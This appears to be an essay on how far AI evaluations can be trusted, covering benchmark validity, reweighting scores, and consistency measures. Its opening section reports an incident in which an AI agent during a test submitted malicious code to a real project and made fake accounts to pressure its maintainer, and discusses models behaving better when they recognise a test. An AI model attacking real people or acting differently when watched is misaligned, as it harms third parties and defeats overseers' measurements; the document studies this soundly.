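An AI system may detect differences between a test and real use, and behave differently because of them. A cooling controller could do this without anything like suspicion, by learning one behaviour for perfectly steady thermometer readings, which occur only in the twin, and another for noisy ones. But a language model can also reason in words about whether a website is fake, and some do so frequently.

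A test may overstate the danger if the agent concludes that nothing around it is real and takes a harmful action it would avoid in actual use. It may also understate the danger, because an agent that concludes that someone is testing its conduct may behave unusually well.

The second error can be mistaken for progress. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it treats as real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of all tests, the measured rate of rule-breaking is 5%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though it behaves the same in real use.

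The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, faced both difficulties after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with open internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated character.

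In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in a closed simulation. They edited the AI system's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attack rate didn't fall, even though Mythos 5, when asked directly, increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. Its belief that the target was simulated therefore can't fully explain the attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish the task.

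Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight AI systems through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and newer Claude systems did so in 1% or fewer. But the newer systems also remarked much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. Anthropic investigated related incidents and found that biased reasoning had decreased in its newer systems. It offers some evidence that updated training environments are responsible. It also reports that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and that it has since added tests for it.

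OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its written reasoning included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often.

A more realistic copy would help, and AISI is working on one. The most realistic test would use the open internet and real people, but that is how the incident happened. A developer can reduce that danger by keeping the agent's actions inside a sealed copy while taking the emails, files and past work it sees from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the AI system wrote that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway, so an agent's statement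 that a target is fake is a poor reason to disregard what it did.

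## Judging what an AI evaluation is useful for

A test of an AI system is a model of deployment, so evaluators can also ask Box's question about how wrong it can be. Nobody can test a system on every input it might receive, so evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark as an approximation of a test on every possible input.

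Suppose the owner of the invented data centre wants the booking agent to change customers' server bookings without staff approving each change. The agent has scored 90% on a test of 500 requests. That test simplifies the job in at least four ways.

| Part of the test | What it stands in for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sampled requests | Everything customers will ask for | Real requests may be harder |
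| A check that the final booking is right | What the customer wants | The agent may book the right server and tell the customer the wrong date |
| The agent's most expensive reasoning setting | The cheaper setting the owner will pay for | The cheaper setting may cause more mistakes |
| One session of ten minutes | Bookings that customers amend for weeks | The agent may lose track of an earlier change |

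The test set-up alone can determine how two AI systems compare. Ide and colleagues tested two robot policies that both succeeded about 98% of the time from a benchmark's standard starting positions. When they moved the target object to places where a third policy usually succeeded, one succeeded 89.5% of the time and the other 22.1%. Adding two irrelevant words to the instructions lowered another policy's success rate by 76 percentage points. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation, all of which often differ in real products.

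### How to read a score

An owner can read a score in four steps:

1. State the decision and the result it requires.
2. List the test's simplifications.
3. Ask which of them could move the result far enough to reverse the decision.
4. Look for evidence on those, and leave the rest alone.

Suppose staff approval of the booking agent's work costs $8 per request and catches every mistake, while a mistake that reaches a customer costs $40. Dropping the approval saves money only if the agent succeeds on more than 80% of requests. At 90%, the owner would save an average of $4 per request.

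The score can therefore be almost ten points too high without changing the decision. If the test's customers spell better than real ones, and this raises the score by perhaps two points, the owner can ignore it. Too many easy requests could raise the score by much more, so the owner should find out how hard the real requests are. Spending an afternoon sorting last month's emails by difficulty would be more useful than adding another thousand test questions of the same kind.

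### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers that introduced these benchmarks gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27.0% relied partly on convenience samples, meaning tasks that were easy to obtain.

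Reusing existing questions because they are convenient can limit what a benchmark's score predicts. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the score doesn't predict how well a language model will handle larger numbers.

They also judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics. It is less clear what a high score shows about logical reasoning in general, which some people take it to measure. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because AI models had seen the originals in training.

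The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves. Bean and colleagues judged mainly what the papers reported. A benchmark might be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, but its users have no way to tell.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If two tests both measure bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. But the rankings from different bias tests often agreed only weakly, as did those from tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

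Scores on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, agreed better with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the AI model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. A company that uses BBQ accuracy to choose an AI model for screening job applicants may therefore be selecting for better reasoning, and the model it chooses could still be biased.

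Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that two tests tended to agree if a language model marked both. Once they allowed for this, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, though. "Bias", for example, may cover several unrelated faults, and good tests of different faults needn't agree.

### External validity

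A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. The booking test could accurately measure an AI's skill at changing bookings on a copied website and still mislead the owner about how it will perform on the real site, which times out every few minutes.

The same feature of a test can distort a measurement or limit where it applies, depending on what the evaluator claims. Suppose the test stops the agent after a fixed amount of text. The limit distorts the score if the evaluator claims it shows what the agent is capable of. If the evaluator claims only to describe the agent under that limit, the score is fine, but it may not carry over to a product with a different limit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses such a limit to show why evaluators have to state their claim first.

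There is little evidence on how well evaluation results carry over to real use. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the link between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness as relatively unmapped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings, which fits the results with human customers and software maintainers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns against mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. For instance, a pupil who gets more homework right with an AI tutor may do no better in an exam without it.

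### Easy tests and hard deployments

The booking agent's 90% combines two very different results. It succeeded on 98% of the easy requests and 58% of the hard ones, and 80% of the test was easy:

0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90%

When the owner sorts last month's emails, only 40% are easy. With that mix, the expected success rate is:

0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 58 = 74%

This is below the 80% the owner needs. Removing staff approval would now lose $2.40 per request instead of saving $4, although the agent hasn't changed and every answer in the test was marked correctly.

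Reweighting can also change which agent scores best. Suppose a rival agent succeeds on 92% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones. It would score 87.6% on the test, which is lower than the first agent, but 78.8% on the real mix, which is almost five points higher.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same correction, weighting the score in each domain by how often users meet that domain. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) instead removes test items until the rest have roughly the right mix of difficulty. The booking team could do this by keeping all 100 hard requests and 67 of the 400 easy ones.

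Both methods correct the mix of requests, but neither adds evidence about the hard ones. The standard error rises from 1.1 points for the original score of 90% to 3.0 points for the reweighted score of 74%, because the reweighted score depends mostly on the 100 hard requests. The team would need about 725 hard requests in total to make the new estimate as precise as the original.

Reweighting also works only if "hard" means the same in the test and in real use. If the test's hard requests involve two servers and the real ones involve twenty, 58% is the wrong number to put in the formula. Nor can reweighting reveal errors that the scoring rule doesn't check for, such as the agent telling customers the wrong date.

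A kind of request that the test lacks is worse, because there is no score to reweight. Say 10% of real customers send a photograph of an invoice, and the test has no photographs. If the agent's success rate on these is *s*, and the other 90% of requests have the mix above, its overall rate is:

0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × *s*

The result lies between 66.6% and 76.6%, whatever *s* is. The owner doesn't need to test photographs, because even a perfect score on them would leave the agent below the required 80%. If the requirement were 70%, the decision would depend on whether *s* is above 34%, and a small trial with photographs would be worth running.

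The missing part can be much larger than 10%. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) grouped the contents of three document collections by meaning and found that existing search benchmarks left 40% to 50% of the groups untested. If the booking test missed 45% of real requests, the same calculation would give a range from 41% to 86%, which is too wide to be of much use.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

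Even a test with the right mix contains only some of the possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well an AI model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

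Suppose an AI model takes a 200-question test many times and always gets the same 160 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all questions of the same kind, is uncertain because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder for it. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%.

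Suppose a second AI model always gets 166 right, including 20 that the first misses, but misses 14 that the first gets right. It is certainly better on this test, by three points. Across similar questions, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the first model could be better. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs of real AI models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who wants to use the AI model on new questions needs to compare generalised accuracy.

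Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields. In a simple version, the probability *p* of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The method treats the difficulties of the test items as a random sample from a population and estimates how much they vary. In tests with 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave accuracy estimates similar to the simple average, with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the population of difficulties, which evaluators can only partly check.

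The method can also show what kind of extra testing would help. A set of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on each question, but their success varied more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore learn little from repeating the same table questions and more from writing new ones.

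However, generalised accuracy doesn't correct the booking agent's score, because it describes a population of questions like those in the test. If 80% of the test is easy, so is 80% of that population, and the agent's generalised accuracy is still about 90%. A narrow interval around 90% would be correct but still lead the owner to the wrong decision.

### Humanity's First Exam

An average score can also hide how often a system fails at something it can usually do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with different names, wording or layout.

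On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

If mistakes occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 97.5% of questions right four times out of four. Nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time, so asking again wouldn't have helped. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between tries.

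The more useful figure depends on the decision. If a person checks each answer, the single-try score is a reasonable guide to how much correcting they will have to do. If the booking agent has to read 16 simple details from a customer's screenshots, and one error ruins the order, the stricter measure better reflects the job. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

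These scores came from the highest reasoning setting tested for each model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the stricter measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at its low setting, and an owner who plans to use that setting should rely on the lower score. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on questions about what is in an image. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

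Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one AI model in an earlier panel had got it wrong, so the exam over-represents known weak spots and the 86% does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because they answered each original question only once and none of the variants. Working without calculators or other tools, they got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best AI models.

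### The case against Box's maxim

People often use "all models are wrong, but some are useful" to end an argument. Eric Murphy, a mathematician and strategist for the US Air Force, objects to this in *Right, Wrong, & Relevant* (The Strategy Bridge, 2015). Murphy argues that people use the first half of the saying to excuse a model's errors and the second half to justify using it anyway. This leaves an undefined term, "useful", as the only criterion.

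Murphy's example is a diagram in the 2015 US National Military Strategy that places every kind of conflict on one continuous scale. The diagram is useful in that it simplifies a complicated subject, but it could lead planners to think that small and large conflicts differ only in degree and call for the same methods. Murphy prefers to ask whether a model is "right in the ways that matter", and wants people to stop using the maxim when they make decisions.

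A vendor whose AI benchmark has been criticised can reply that no benchmark is perfect and that customers find this one useful. They may well find it useful, because a single number makes it easy to choose between products and to defend the choice to a manager, but a number picked at random would have both advantages too.

Murphy objects to how people use Box's saying, but quotes Box's other version with approval because it ties usefulness to how wrong the model is. Dropping the saying wouldn't solve the problem by itself. People could just as easily say a model is "right in the ways that matter" without checking, and somebody still has to decide which ways matter.

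### Escaping from model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe a more technical way to fool oneself. Their model-land is an imaginary world where people judge simulations by comparing them with other simulations, and where whatever is best in the simulation is also best in reality. Researchers are comfortable there because every quantity is defined and all the statistical methods work. But they can't use a model to foresee anything it leaves out. Thompson and Smith note that economic models without a financial sector may have been unable to produce a banking collapse like the one in 2007–8.

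AI evaluation has its own model-land, because evaluators often support a new benchmark by showing that its scores agree with those of older benchmarks, and many use one AI model to mark another. Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the answers in their exam and Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures. Claude flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly defensible. This is somewhat reassuring, especially as the questions have short answers that people had checked. For longer work, such as a legal brief, two AI models might easily agree because they miss the same errors.

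Comparing models with models has some use. When two tests of "bias" rank AI systems in different orders, as Desai and colleagues found, a buyer learns that at least one of them doesn't measure what the buyer had in mind. Agreement is less informative, since it may only mean that the tests share a marking method.

Thompson and Smith offer two ways out. The first is to make repeated predictions about data the model hasn't seen and compare them with what happens. This suits "weather-like" tasks, where results arrive quickly and often. The booking agent's work fits this description, since it may handle hundreds of requests a week.

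In "climate-like" tasks, the result comes too late or too rarely for such checks. One such task is predicting how the agent would behave in a once-a-decade power failure, when every customer writes at once. For these tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend an explicit expert judgement about how far to trust the model. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts gave only about a two-thirds chance that the global temperature in 2100 would fall within the range that climate models gave as 90% likely. An evaluator could similarly report that the agent passed every simulated power failure, and estimate a one-in-four chance that the simulation leaves out something important. The estimate would be rough, but omitting it would imply that the simulation is perfect.

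### Usefulness that can fail

The best reply to these critics is to define "useful" in advance, as the cooling team did for its twin, by setting a limit that the results could exceed. Suppose the developers improve the booking agent until its reweighted score is 88%. The owner needs 80%, so the test is good enough for this decision if it overstates the real success rate by less than eight points. The owner writes down this limit, and staff continue to approve every change for the next 1,000 requests while recording how often the agent was right. If the agent succeeds on 77% of them, the test has failed because it overstated the success rate by 11 points.

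Setting the limit in advance doesn't prevent every abuse. A vendor can choose a limit so generous that any test would meet it, or set one for a quantity nobody cares about. The person who would be harmed by a mistake should therefore set the limit, or at least approve it. Some useful results also can't be specified beforehand. The evaluator who first noticed an agent giving customers the wrong date probably wasn't looking for that. Such a discovery is a good reason to design a new test, which can have its own limit.

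When the only available test misses its limit, people will be tempted to keep using it. Thompson and Smith call it "a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast simply because it is the best available, and they count ruling out a set of models as a real contribution to a decision. If the data centre's owner rules out the booking test, they will have to pay $8 a request for staff approval until somebody builds a better test.
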